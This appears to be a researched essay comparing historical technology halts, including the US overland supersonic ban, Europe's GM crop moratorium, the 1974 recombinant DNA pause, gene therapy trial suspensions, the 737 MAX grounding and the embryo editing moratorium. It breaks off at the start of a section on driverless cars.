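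On 25 July 2000 an Air France Concorde ran over a strip of metal while taking off from Paris. A tyre burst, debris ruptured a fuel tank, and the aircraft crashed in flames, killing 113 people. Photographs of the burning plane appeared around the world. The British and French authorities withdrew Concorde's certificate, and engineers fitted stronger tyres and lined the fuel tanks. Like most grounded airliners, Concorde returned to service, in November 2001.

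Air France and British Airways retired Concorde in 2003, citing falling passenger numbers and rising maintenance costs. The crash may have put some passengers off, but it is hard to say how many because air travel in general had slumped after the attacks of September 2001. The crash killed 113 people and stopped Concorde flights for about fifteen months, while the sonic boom, a nuisance that killed nobody, has kept airliners from flying at supersonic speed over the United States for 53 years. Engineers could fix the specific cause of the crash, but the boom was part of every normal flight.

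### Why the rule lasted

The speed limit weakened the incentive to make sonic booms quieter, because no investor could count on selling a quieter airliner. One commenter warned in 1973 that a company would have to pay for designs, prototypes and tests before it could start to find out whether its aircraft would be allowed to fly. The FAA answered that companies must weigh that risk themselves. Geoengineering has a similar difficulty, since its opponents cite a lack of evidence that only experiments could supply. The difficulty was less severe for supersonic flight, because the rule permitted tests and NASA, the American space agency, kept studying quieter booms with public money.

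The rule also included no condition for ending the ban. The FAA agreed that it should review the ban as knowledge improved, but it set no date for a review and no level of boom that would be low enough. An operator could in principle get permission for flights with no measurable boom, but this was an exception for that operator, not a criterion for lifting the ban. The agency proposed noise standards for supersonic take-offs and landings in 1990 and withdrew them in 1994. In 2021 it made test permits easier to apply for but kept the ban unchanged.

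Few people stood to gain from repeal. Ordinary jets already crossed the country in five or six hours, and few passengers would pay a lot more to save two or three hours, while everyone living under the routes would hear the booms. After 1971 no large American manufacturer was close to selling a supersonic airliner, so for decades nobody had a strong commercial reason to fight the ban. The ban was therefore never expensive enough to test how firmly the public supported it.

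### The move to repeal

By the 2020s a few start-ups had such a reason. On 10 February 2025 one of them, Boom Supersonic, flew its XB-1 test aircraft faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground. The technique, called Mach cutoff, works because sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, which bends the shock waves upwards before they reach it. Even in good conditions it works only up to about Mach 1.3, whereas Concorde flew at Mach 2.

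In June 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the FAA to repeal the ban and replace it with a noise standard. That August the agency held eight listening sessions with manufacturers and trade associations. The proposal it signed on 30 June 2026 would allow aircraft to exceed Mach 1 over land if the operator showed that the pressure jump on the ground would stay at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot. That is about a tenth of the typical boom near the flight path in the first weeks of the Oklahoma City tests.

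The proposal would therefore still keep out the booms that the public rejected in the 1960s, along with quieter ones that exceed the limit. The FAA says that the old concerns "remain true today". NASA is testing an experimental aircraft, the X-59, whose shape is meant to keep the shock waves from merging, so that people on the ground hear only a "sonic thump" (Rowe, 2026, *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft*). NASA plans to study how communities react to the thump, and the FAA wants more research before it lets airliners make the same sound. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body that sets standards for airlines, does not expect to finish its own limit for such booms until 2031.

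For now, the ban is still in force. Public comments on the proposal closed on 17 August 2026, and National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) reports that environmental and noise groups were already signalling opposition. The FAA must also set limits on take-off and landing noise before it can certify a new airliner, and it hopes to finish both rules by mid-2027, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026). In March 2026 the House passed a bill that would require the agency to allow boom-free flights over land, which would make the change harder for a later administration to undo. The bill was still before the Senate that summer.

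## Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Union (EU) approved no new genetically modified (GM) crop or food between late 1998 and May 2004, and European farmers now grow only one GM crop, even though no regulator has confirmed a case of an approved GM food making anyone ill. Unlike supersonic aircraft, which people under the flight path could hear, GM food had nothing wrong with it that people could see or taste.

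A GM crop carries a gene, often from another species, that scientists inserted in the laboratory. Researchers paused some early gene-splicing experiments in 1974, but the crops reached farms only in the 1990s. Most of the first GM crops could survive a weedkiller or produce their own insecticide.

### Mad cow disease

In the 1980s British cattle began to die of BSE, or mad cow disease, which spread through feed made from the remains of other cattle. For years ministers told the public that beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a burger in front of the cameras. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that ten people, most of them young, had developed a new and fatal brain disease, and that BSE was the most likely cause. The EU banned exports of British beef a week later. The human disease killed about 180 people in Britain.

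BSE gave people a good reason to doubt officials who called a food safe, though it had nothing to do with genetic modification. The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'* summarises the view of the policy scholar Moore, who traces much of Europe's resistance to a loss of confidence in science after "events that have no direct link to genetic engineering".

### Soya, potatoes and supermarkets

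British shoppers were willing to buy GM food at first. From early 1996, two supermarket chains sold clearly labelled tomato paste made from GM tomatoes at a low price. Nettleton (1999), a critic of the anti-GM campaigners, noted that it had sold briskly at Sainsbury's, which later gave up GM foods altogether.

Shoppers had no such choice with American soya. In 1996 American farmers began to grow soya that the company Monsanto had modified to survive Monsanto's weedkiller, and exporters mixed it with ordinary soya. Many processed foods contain soya, so neither shoppers nor most manufacturers could tell which products included the modified kind. Greenpeace activists met the first shipments at European ports that autumn.

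In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Scotland, said on British television that GM potatoes had stunted rats' growth and weakened their immune systems. Nobody was selling these potatoes, and he had not published the experiment. The institute suspended him within days. In February 1999 a group of scientists publicly took his side. According to *GM Foods* (Birks 2000), sensational British headlines peaked over ten days that month.

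The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, set up a review on 19 February. According to the campaign site GMWatch, it cited public concern over conflicting media reports. In June the Society concluded that the study was flawed and supported no conclusion about harm. The Lancet, a medical journal, still published part of the work in October. Its editor wrote in *Genetically modified food* (Horton, 2000) that the controversy raised wider questions about public trust in science. An institute that suspended a scientist for raising an alarm did not look reassuring to people who remembered BSE, whatever the quality of his experiment.

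Retailers acted faster than governments. The frozen-food chain Iceland took GM ingredients out of its own-brand products in 1998, and the other big British supermarkets followed within about a year, though no law required them to. They could do this cheaply because Brazil still supplied conventional soya and manufacturers could switch to other oils.

It is hard to say how much of this the campaigners caused. In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) estimates, by judgement rather than calculation, that protests made the European moratorium 30 to 50 percentage points more likely. He discloses that he has taken part in protests against AI. He also observes that campaigners talked more about injustice and particular companies than about risk, which may be why the lack of a proven injury weakened their campaign so little.

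### How five governments stopped approvals

Under a 1990 EU law, a company that wanted to sell a GM crop applied to the authorities of one country. If they were satisfied and no other country objected, the crop could be sold throughout the EU. If a country objected, the European Commission, the EU's executive, put a draft decision to a committee of national officials, in which larger countries had more votes. Approval took 62 of the 87 votes, according to BioWorld, so any group of countries with 26 votes could block it.

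When the committee deadlocked, the Commission's draft went to the national ministers. If they could not agree either, the law required the Commission to adopt it. The Commission did so in January 1997, when it approved an insect-resistant maize that most governments opposed. Austria and Luxembourg promptly banned the maize at home. A blocking minority could delay an approval but could not legally stop it. The moratorium worked because after that experience the Commission stopped pushing approvals through.

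By October 1998, when the EU approved two GM carnations, it had authorised 18 GM plants, according to a timeline in the Czech publication Enviweb. Approvals then stopped. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, which together had 30 votes in the EU Council, declared that they would suspend new authorisations until the EU adopted rules on labelling GM products and tracing them from farm to shop. A Canadian government *Chronology* notes that six other countries called for a "thoroughly precautionary approach", and that the two declarations formalised a halt already in force. A Commission spokesman told The Independent that there had not been a large enough majority for approvals for a year, and that 11 applications were waiting.

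Unlike the American ban on supersonic flight, this de facto moratorium began with an exit condition, but the governments that set the condition could add to it. edie's *EU* reports that ministers agreed at the same June meeting on the outline of a stricter approval law, with traceability and a ten-year limit on each approval. In December 2000, when that law was almost finished, the environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, said that governments now wanted to see further proposals before approvals restarted, according to GMWatch's *EU says GMO "ban" to stay until at least mid-2001*, a reposted news report. In February 2003 another commissioner, David Byrne, argued that approvals could restart because ministers had agreed on labelling. Times Higher Education's *GMO opponents argue against lifting of EU moratorium* (2003) reports that Germany, France and four other countries refused because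 the labelling rules were not yet law.

Those rules took effect in April 2004. On 19 May the Commission approved a sweet corn made by the Swiss company Syngenta, for eating but not for growing. Scott, in *Euro GM moratorium ends*, notes that both the committee and the ministers had failed to reach a decision. Although the opponents had not changed their minds, the Commission had gone back to using its power to decide when the committee and ministers were deadlocked, now that the labelling law had removed the opponents' stated reason for waiting and the United States had filed a trade complaint.

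### The trade ruling and the opt-out

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. The American government argued in Times Higher Education that the EU was blocking exports without a valid scientific basis. A WTO panel issued its report in September 2006. *European Communities—Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (Bodansky and Lester, 2007) calls it by far the longest panel report in the organisation's history. The panel found that the EU had operated a general moratorium, which unduly delayed approvals, and that several countries' own bans broke the rules because they were not based on proper risk assessments.

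Both sides could claim some success from the ruling. The panel did not examine whether GM products were safe or whether the EU could require approval before sale, according to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's summary of its interim findings, *From 800 pages to 1* (2006). The ruling also had little practical effect, since approvals had restarted two years earlier.

The national bans were harder to remove than the moratorium. In July 2004, the European Food Safety Authority, the EU's scientific adviser on food, found that the latest evidence from the countries with bans did not invalidate the original risk assessments, according to Times Higher Education's *GMOs*. The Commission then asked ministers to order the countries to lift the bans. LabOnline's *EU ministers uphold sovereign right to ban GMOs* reports that 22 of the 25 governments voted in 2005 to keep them.

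A 2015 directive ended this argument by letting countries forbid their farmers to grow an EU-approved GM crop without claiming that the crop is dangerous. They can instead give reasons such as land use, farm policy or social effects. Within months, 17 of the 28 member states had opted out for their whole territory, along with four regions, including Scotland and Wales.

European farmers grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998. Nearly all of it is in Spain, where moth caterpillars that bore into the stalks do serious damage, and a little is in Portugal. Harrison puts Europe's share of the world's GM crops at 0.05 per cent.

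The EU still imports large amounts of GM soya to feed farm animals, and the law does not require a label on the resulting meat, milk or eggs. Replacing that feed would be expensive, unlike removing soya oil from biscuits. European shoppers have therefore never had to choose between cheap meat and their objection to GM crops, so they have had little reason to reach the stage in Downs's cycle where the cost of a remedy weakens support for it.

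### StarLink in the United States

The United States had its own GM food scandal in September 2000. The Environmental Protection Agency had approved StarLink, an insect-resistant maize, only for animal feed and industrial use, because its insecticidal protein broke down slowly in digestion, as some allergens do. A coalition of campaign groups paid for tests of supermarket food, which found traces of StarLink in taco shells.

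The manufacturer, Kraft, recalled the shells, and other companies recalled about 300 products. Aventis, which had developed StarLink, gave up its licence, and the government helped buy back seed. Federal scientists tested the blood of people who thought the maize had given them an allergic reaction and found no sign that it had. The agency then stopped approving crops only as animal feed when people might end up eating them.

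StarLink did not lead to a general moratorium in the United States, although it seems a more likely trigger than anything that happened in Europe, since it involved an unapproved product, a regulatory failure and well-known brands. The obvious fix was to withdraw one variety and leave the rest alone. American farmers also had a great deal to lose from a general halt. *More than a Food Fight*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that GM seed then accounted for over half of the country's soya, a quarter of its maize and more than 70 per cent of its cotton.

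### Why the two sides of the Atlantic differed

*Worlds apart* (Gaskell, Bauer and colleagues, 1999) compared European and American opinion surveys from 1996 and 1997 and studied press coverage and policy from 1984 to 1996. Europeans were more hostile to GM food than Americans were, and ignorance of biology did not explain the gap. The paper linked it to heavier press coverage in Europe, more menacing ideas there about what GM food was, and much lower trust in regulators.

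The surveys came before the Pusztai affair, so the gap already existed when the British newspapers took up the story. But they came after the BSE announcement, and a single comparison made then can't show how much BSE had contributed to the gap.

BSE probably helps to explain the reaction of British newspapers and shoppers, but it does not explain which countries stopped the approvals. Britain, Ireland and Portugal had the most infected cattle in the EU, yet their governments were among the four that signed neither declaration in June 1999. Austria had found no cases, but it was one of the first countries to oppose GM crops, and about a fifth of its voters signed a petition against them in 1997.

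*The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States*, a paper for a Council on Foreign Relations workshop, offers a broader political explanation, treating the GM dispute as one result of a recent change in how Europe regulated risk in general. This accounts better for countries like Austria and Denmark, but it doesn't explain why Europe changed.

The commercial evidence supports the same conclusion. A few large chains sold most of Britain's groceries, many under their own brands, so a handful of executives could remove GM ingredients from most of the country's shops. European farmers had barely begun to grow GM crops and lost little when approvals stopped. Spain kept growing GM maize, which solved a real problem there.

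The rules differed too. American agencies regulated GM crops under existing laws and could approve one without a vote by politicians. In Europe, each new crop could come before 15 governments, and a minority of them could delay it.

Later American opinion suggests that these differences in rules and interests mattered more than the difference in trust. *Historical Examples of Opposition to Technological Progress* cites a survey in which about 39 per cent of American adults thought GM foods were worse for health than other foods, yet the United States never stopped approving them. Low trust can explain why Europeans disliked GM food, but halting approvals also required a veto point and an industry too small to fight back.

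### Scientists and the public since the moratorium

Most scientists think approved GM foods are safe to eat. *Historical Examples of Opposition to Technological Progress* reports that 88 per cent of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science held this view, but only 14 per cent of American adults believed that almost all scientists agreed. Many of those members are not specialists, but the US National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found no sign that GM foods on the market were riskier than conventional ones.

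The best-known study on the other side reported more tumours in rats that ate GM maize. The journal that published it in 2012 retracted it the next year after examining the data and the peer review, as Food Safety News' *Controversial Seralini GMO Study Retracted from Journal* (2013) reports.

Critics still dispute the consensus. *Agricultural GMOs and their associated pesticides*, a journal article, objects to other researchers classing criticism of GM crops as misinformation. *GMO Science For Sale*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, cites a 2011 review of 94 studies, which found that authors with ties to industry were more likely to report favourable results. That is a fair reason to discount company research, though publicly funded reviews have reached much the same conclusions. The critics have a stronger case about farming than about food, because heavy use of one weedkiller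 on resistant crops has produced weeds that it no longer kills.

Reassurance about safety may not address what many people object to. In *Biotechnology and the European public*, Gaskell, Allum and colleagues found widespread opposition to GM food in much of Europe but continued support for medical uses of the same techniques. Medicines have obvious benefits for patients, whereas the first GM crops mostly benefited farmers and seed companies. *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2004) argues that many people reject GM food because they see no benefit in it, and questions the common view that opponents simply misjudge the risk.

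Opposition outlasted the moratorium. In the EU's 2010 Eurobarometer survey, opponents of GM food outnumbered supporters by about three to one. Concern may have eased since then, though part of the apparent fall comes from a change in survey method. In 2010, 66 per cent of Europeans said they were worried about GM ingredients when asked about each risk in turn. In 2019, 27 per cent chose them from a list as one of their main concerns about food.

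### Who paid for the halt

European shoppers lost very little money. The clearest losses fell on American maize farmers, who planted varieties that the EU had not approved. Because grain from different farms is mixed before export, they lost most of the European market. Their industry estimated the loss at about $300 million a year. It had an interest in that figure, but exports certainly collapsed.

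European opinion also affected which crops companies developed elsewhere. In May 2004 Monsanto dropped its plans for a weedkiller-resistant wheat. RAND's *Perceptions of Food That Are an Ocean Apart* (2004) explains that many farmers in the United States and Canada feared they could not sell it in Europe and Japan. Consumers were a bigger obstacle than the moratorium, which was ending that month.

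The most serious claim is that the moratorium contributed to some developing countries' decisions to restrict GM trade and research. The United States made this argument to the WTO panel, according to UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body. The EU answered that it was defending every country's right to assess GM products carefully before allowing them on the market. The usual example is Zambia, which refused American maize as food aid during a severe shortage in 2002. Its government worried about health, and feared that GM grain would spread into local crops and that the country would then lose its exports to Europe.

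European policy probably had some influence on that decision, but the harm is hard to establish. The World Food Programme found other grain for much of the country, and nobody has produced a reliable count of deaths from the refusal. Estimates of what African or Asian farmers lost by not planting GM crops are even less reliable, because their governments had other reasons for caution and many of the crops that might have helped were not ready.

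### A new law for gene-edited plants

Newer techniques can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point, or add a gene from a closely related plant. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the existing GM rules covered plants made with such techniques. The Commission proposed lighter rules in 2023, and negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed on a text on 4 December 2025. Parliament gave final approval on 17 June 2026, by 431 votes to 201 with 29 abstentions, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026).

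The law divides plants made with these "new genomic techniques" into two groups. Plants with a few changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will be exempt from most of the GM rules. Their seed will need a label, but the food will not. Plants that tolerate weedkillers or make a known insecticide, the two traits that defined the first GM crops, cannot qualify for this group and stay under the old system. All other gene-edited plants must still go through risk assessment and carry labels, and countries may forbid farmers to grow them (European Parliament, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026). Organic farmers may not use plants from either group.

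Europe has relaxed its restrictions by exempting some plants, without asking the public to accept the crops it rejected in the 1990s. Supporters could also point to benefits, such as resistance to drought and disease, that the earlier crops mostly lacked.

The law entered into force on 16 July 2026, but the European Commission states that it will apply only from 17 July 2028 and that the existing GM rules cover these plants until then. Slovakia has asked the EU's Court of Justice to strike down the law. taz's *Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen* reports that a group of GM-free food companies and farming associations has brought a separate case before the EU's General Court, arguing that even a small genetic change can have large effects and that pollen will carry the new plants' genes into their crops. Austria voted against the law, and its main organic farmers' association, BIO AUSTRIA (2026),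 wants the government to support Slovakia and to allow no release of gene-edited plants until the court has ruled.

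## Pauses that ended: gene research, gene therapy and the Boeing 737 MAX

In 1974, the biologists developing gene splicing put off some of their own experiments, then resumed them seven months later. The table lists this pause and five other halts for comparison with the lasting bans. Of the six, only the halt on editing human embryos for pregnancy is still in force.

| Halt | Trigger | Who imposed it | Exit condition | Outcome |
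| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some gene-splicing experiments, July 1974 | Fear of new germs, without any accident | Biologists, voluntarily | Better knowledge of the hazards, or a way to contain them | Resumed under safety rules after 7 months |
| Riskier gene splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts, July 1976 | Harvard's plan for a new laboratory | City council | A report by a board of residents | Allowed under a city law after 7 months |
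| Gene therapy trials at a University of Pennsylvania institute, January 2000 | A volunteer's death | US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Correcting the faults inspectors had found | The institute gave up human trials |
| US trials using retroviruses in blood stem cells, January 2003 | Leukaemia in two children in a French trial | FDA | Safeguards for patients | Eased after 3 months |
| Boeing 737 MAX flights, March 2019 | Two crashes that killed 346 people | Aviation regulators worldwide | Repairs and new pilot training | Cleared to fly in the US after 20 months |
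| Pregnancies from gene-edited embryos | Birth of edited twins in China, 2018, though many of the laws are older | Governments, backed by scientific societies | Evidence of safety and broad public agreement | Still in force |

### The scientists' pause of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from different sources, often different species. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. When she described the plan at a summer course, the instructor telephoned Berg and urged him to stop. Berg saw little danger at first but suspended the work that winter, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

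By 1973 other researchers had shown that bacteria would easily copy foreign DNA, including a frog's. The National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee on the risks, and in July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria antibiotic resistance that their species did not already have. The other was joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. The letter asked scientists to wait until they understood the hazards better or had a way to stop the new molecules from spreading. It also called for a conference, which would give scientists a chance to decide whether to lift the moratorium. Biologists kept to the moratorium even though some disagreed with it, according to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*.

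About 150 molecular biologists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed to resume their research. They matched the precautions for each experiment to its estimated risk. Some precautions were physical, such as air locks, and others biological, such as strains of bacteria unlikely to spread to people. A few experiments remained off limits. In the summer of 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the country's biomedical research, issued guidelines based largely on this agreement, with four levels of physical containment from P1 to P4.

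The pause ended quickly mainly because the people who had called it wanted to get back to work. They had chosen which experiments to stop, and they decided what counted as safe enough. Laboratories already knew how to contain dangerous microbes, so nobody had to invent a remedy. Money was also at stake. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique on behalf of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed the letter. And scientists feared what others might impose on them. According to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*, one participant warned that doing nothing would lead to a public backlash and legislation.

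It also helped that the test was technical. The biologist David Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out discussion of genetic engineering in humans and of military uses. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss who would benefit from the technology and who would decide, but left him out. Critics have objected to this narrow agenda ever since, with some justification, but if the conference had also had to settle Signer's questions, it probably would not have finished in three and a half days.

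The NIH began to relax its guidelines in late 1978. Researchers had found that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot process, so a stray animal gene was unlikely to work in a bacterium. Berg said in 2007 that his committee had overestimated the risks but had been sensible to be careful when it had no data. The mistake had delayed most of the experiments by only a few months.

The guidelines were harder to enforce than the pause had been. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone an insulin gene, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. After discovering the breach, they kept working with the results for about a month and eventually destroyed them.

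### The Cambridge moratorium

The public dispute intensified after scientists had resolved their own disagreements. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes about five years of hearings, draft laws and lawsuits that followed the conference. He directed the NIH for most of that time. The best-known dispute was in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory.

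Mayor Alfred Vellucci had been fighting Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. He also represented East Cambridge, an industrial district whose residents were used to others deciding what to build near their homes. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that Vellucci's lasting contribution was to make the research a matter of public health, over which cities had broad powers. Until then, scientists had treated it as a question for national research policy.

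In July 1976 the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by three months. Scheffler writes that the moratorium covered all recombinant DNA work in the city. *Current Opinion* (1976), published by Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists who wanted a much wider halt, states that it covered only P3 and P4 experiments. The group is probably right, since it complained at the time that other experiments were continuing at Harvard and MIT.

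The scientists' earlier willingness to pause may have made people more suspicious. Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies, told Cambridge Day (2026) that people took it as an admission of guilt.

The council referred the question to a board of residents, none of whom did biological research. They included a clerk, a physician and a nun who worked as a nurse. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that they heard 75 hours of testimony and concluded unanimously that the work could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The council passed these rules into law in February 1977, with Vellucci voting in favour. The law prohibited P4 experiments and set up a permanent committee to oversee the rest.

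Although researchers did not control this halt, it ended about as fast as their own. The council had set a deadline and given the board one question. The board said that the philosophical issues raised by genetic engineering were beyond its remit, much as Baltimore had done at Asilomar.

Companies later came to like Cambridge's rules. In 1980 the biotechnology firm Biogen considered neighbouring towns that had no rules and found their officials nervous. In Cambridge, one of its executives wrote, the battle had already "been fought". Another firm, the Genetics Institute, met angry residents in Somerville and Boston before moving to Cambridge in 1982. By then Vellucci wanted the jobs and tax revenue. He privately told the firm's chief executive that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted him there. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits in the city. Biogen also stressed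 in its documents the need to be near Harvard and MIT, so the rules were not the only attraction and may not have been the main one.

### Gene therapy's short halts and long slump

Gene therapy treats a disease by putting a working gene into a patient's cells, usually with a modified virus. In September 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him an experimental treatment for a disorder that makes ammonia build up in the blood. The virus had set off a severe immune reaction. According to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, diet and drugs controlled his condition well, and he volunteered because the results might help others. *CRISPR Gene Therapy* notes that two monkeys had developed similar fatal liver damage in earlier tests.

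In January 2000 the FDA suspended all human trials at the university's gene therapy institute. Inspectors had found, among other problems, that researchers treated Gelsinger even though his ammonia level was above the trial's limit, and failed to promptly report serious side effects in earlier volunteers. The institute could have resumed trials after correcting these problems, but in May the university decided that the institute would no longer test treatments on people. Trials elsewhere continued under closer supervision.

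The next halt was broader. Doctors in Paris were treating children with X-SCID, or "bubble baby" disease, who are born without a working immune system. They took blood stem cells from each child, used a retrovirus to insert the missing gene, and put the cells back. The treatment worked, but in some children the gene landed near another gene that can cause cancer. After a second child developed a leukaemia-like illness, the FDA halted all American trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells. *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update* reports that the halt began in January 2003, advisers met at the end of February to discuss safeguards, and the FDA eased the halt in April.

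Five of the 20 children treated in the French trial and a similar British one eventually developed leukaemia, and one died. Regulators could still justify more trials because untreated X-SCID usually kills children in infancy, and not every child has a matching bone marrow donor. Gelsinger, by contrast, had been well enough to live without gene therapy.

The FDA halted this group of trials for only three months, but the field struggled for much longer. *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches* dates the first European approval of a gene therapy to 2012. Researchers kept starting new trials, though, and China approved a gene therapy for cancer in 2003, so the paper exaggerates when it claims that the death and the leukaemia cases "basically" brought the development of gene therapies to a halt. Researchers had also promised too much before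 anyone died. In the early years they expected to be treating inherited diseases within a decade, but by 1999 they had little to show for it.

The accidents scared off investors and made trials harder to run, and *Small populations, big impact* adds that overreactions to press coverage caused delays for patients with few other options. But no regulator could have ended this slump by lifting an order, because investors were already free to return. They came back when the treatments improved, largely because researchers had found safer viruses to carry the genes. James Wilson, who had led the Pennsylvania institute, discovered several of these viruses. In 2019 the FDA approved Zolgensma, which uses one of them to treat a fatal muscle-wasting disease in infants. Without the deaths, approvals would probably have come somewhat sooner, but researchers would still have needed better viruses.

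### Why the 737 MAX came back

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea soon after take-off. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in similar circumstances. The two crashes killed 346 people, nearly ten times as many as died in the Hindenburg fire.

After the first crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond to a faulty sensor and let the aircraft keep flying. One crash could be attributed to bad luck or pilot error, but a second in under five months suggested a defect. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and most other countries followed. The FAA was among the last to act, on 13 March.

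Investigators traced both crashes to the same software, MCAS, as the magazine Flying explains. MCAS was supposed to adjust the aircraft's handling by pushing the nose down in certain conditions. It relied on a single sensor, and when that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS repeatedly forced the aircraft into a dive. Boeing rewrote the software to compare two sensors and to limit how often and how strongly it could act.

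The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020 and issued a directive the same day listing the repairs each aircraft needed, so airlines could see exactly what they had to do. FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) explains that this directive would replace the ban for existing American aircraft. AIN's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max* (2020) adds that the agency still had to approve each American airline's revised pilot training, so flights did not resume at once. European regulators did their own review and cleared the aircraft in January 2021. Chinese airlines did not fly it again until January 2023, during a period of poor trade relations with the United States, so the length of the halt depended on more than the exit condition.

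The crashes had a specific cause that Boeing could fix. The Zeppelin company also knew how to fix its problem, but it needed American helium, which Ickes refused to release. Boeing needed approval from the FAA, which was willing to give it once the repairs passed its tests. Making the aircraft safer did not require giving up jet airliners, or even the 737.

The 737 MAX also had far more money behind it than passenger airships had. FlightGlobal reported that airlines had 391 of the aircraft in storage when the grounding ended, that Boeing had built about 450 more without delivering them, and that 737s made up 3,365 of the aircraft in its order backlog. Airlines could not easily switch, because Airbus had already sold years of production of its competing model. By contrast, only one company was flying passenger airships in 1937, and it had one new ship under construction. The pandemic also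 made a long grounding easier to bear, since airlines needed few aircraft in 2020.

The public was angry mostly at Boeing and at the FAA, which had let the company do much of its own safety certification. Flying reported that when the MAX returned, relatives of the victims and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader still objected to the agency's review and its ties to Boeing. They called for better supervision, and Congress passed a law tightening aircraft certification in December 2020. Nobody organised a campaign against air travel, which most people knew was very safe. Passengers who distrusted the MAX could try to avoid it, but airlines often change aircraft at short notice, so a boycott would have been hard to sustain.

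In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA grounded 171 aircraft. They began flying again about three weeks later, after passing inspection.

### Edited embryos, where the halt has held

The subject Baltimore had kept off the agenda at Asilomar came back in November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on embryos that became twin girls, Lulu and Nana. According to *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025), he was trying to make them resistant to HIV. Unlike the effects of Gelsinger's treatment, changes to an embryo's genes can pass to later generations. A Chinese court sent He to prison for three years. Nobody is known to have started a pregnancy with edited embryos since, although a secret attempt would be hard to detect.

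Many countries had banned the practice before He's announcement. Since 2015, the US Congress has forbidden the FDA to consider applications for it. In 2019 a group of scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called in the journal Nature for a global moratorium. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* explains that they wanted an agreement not to allow such pregnancies "unless certain conditions are met", rather than a permanent ban. One condition was broad social consensus that the use was appropriate. Experiments can show whether a method is safe, but no laboratory or company can produce a consensus, and nobody has the authority to declare one.

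The halt has also harmed few people so far. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one, and gene therapy can treat a growing number of children after birth. Most companies in the field sell treatments given after birth and have more to lose from another scandal than from a ban. In May 2025, their trade body joined two scientific societies in calling for a ten-year global moratorium. One of the societies, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT, 2025), cited the lack of evidence on safety, the small number of uses and the lack of ethical consensus. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out that the statement has no legal force.

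A few start-ups now want to edit embryos. Preventive, a company in San Francisco, announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether this could be made safe. Another American company, Manhattan Genomics, aims to prevent inherited diseases this way. That November, ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) rejected claims that the technology was ready. The available evidence supports ISCT's position. In June 2026 ISCT drew attention to a report that base editing, a newer and more precise method, had corrected some mutations in human embryos but created others.

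Better methods may eventually resolve the safety objection. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) argues for waiting at least ten years, citing lack of medical need and unresolved questions of ethics and governance as well as safety. The American restriction could end sooner, because it is a clause in a spending law that Congress has to renew every year.

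## Driverless cars and facial recognition

Driverless cars and police facial recognition were among the first uses of AI to meet enough opposition for authorities to halt them in some places. Driverless cars killed a pedestrian in 2018 and badly injured another in 2023. Facial recognition has led police to arrest innocent people. Both technologies are still spreading. Driverless taxis run in more American cities than ever, and some governments that banned police from using facial recognition have changed their minds.

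### The death of Elaine Herzberg

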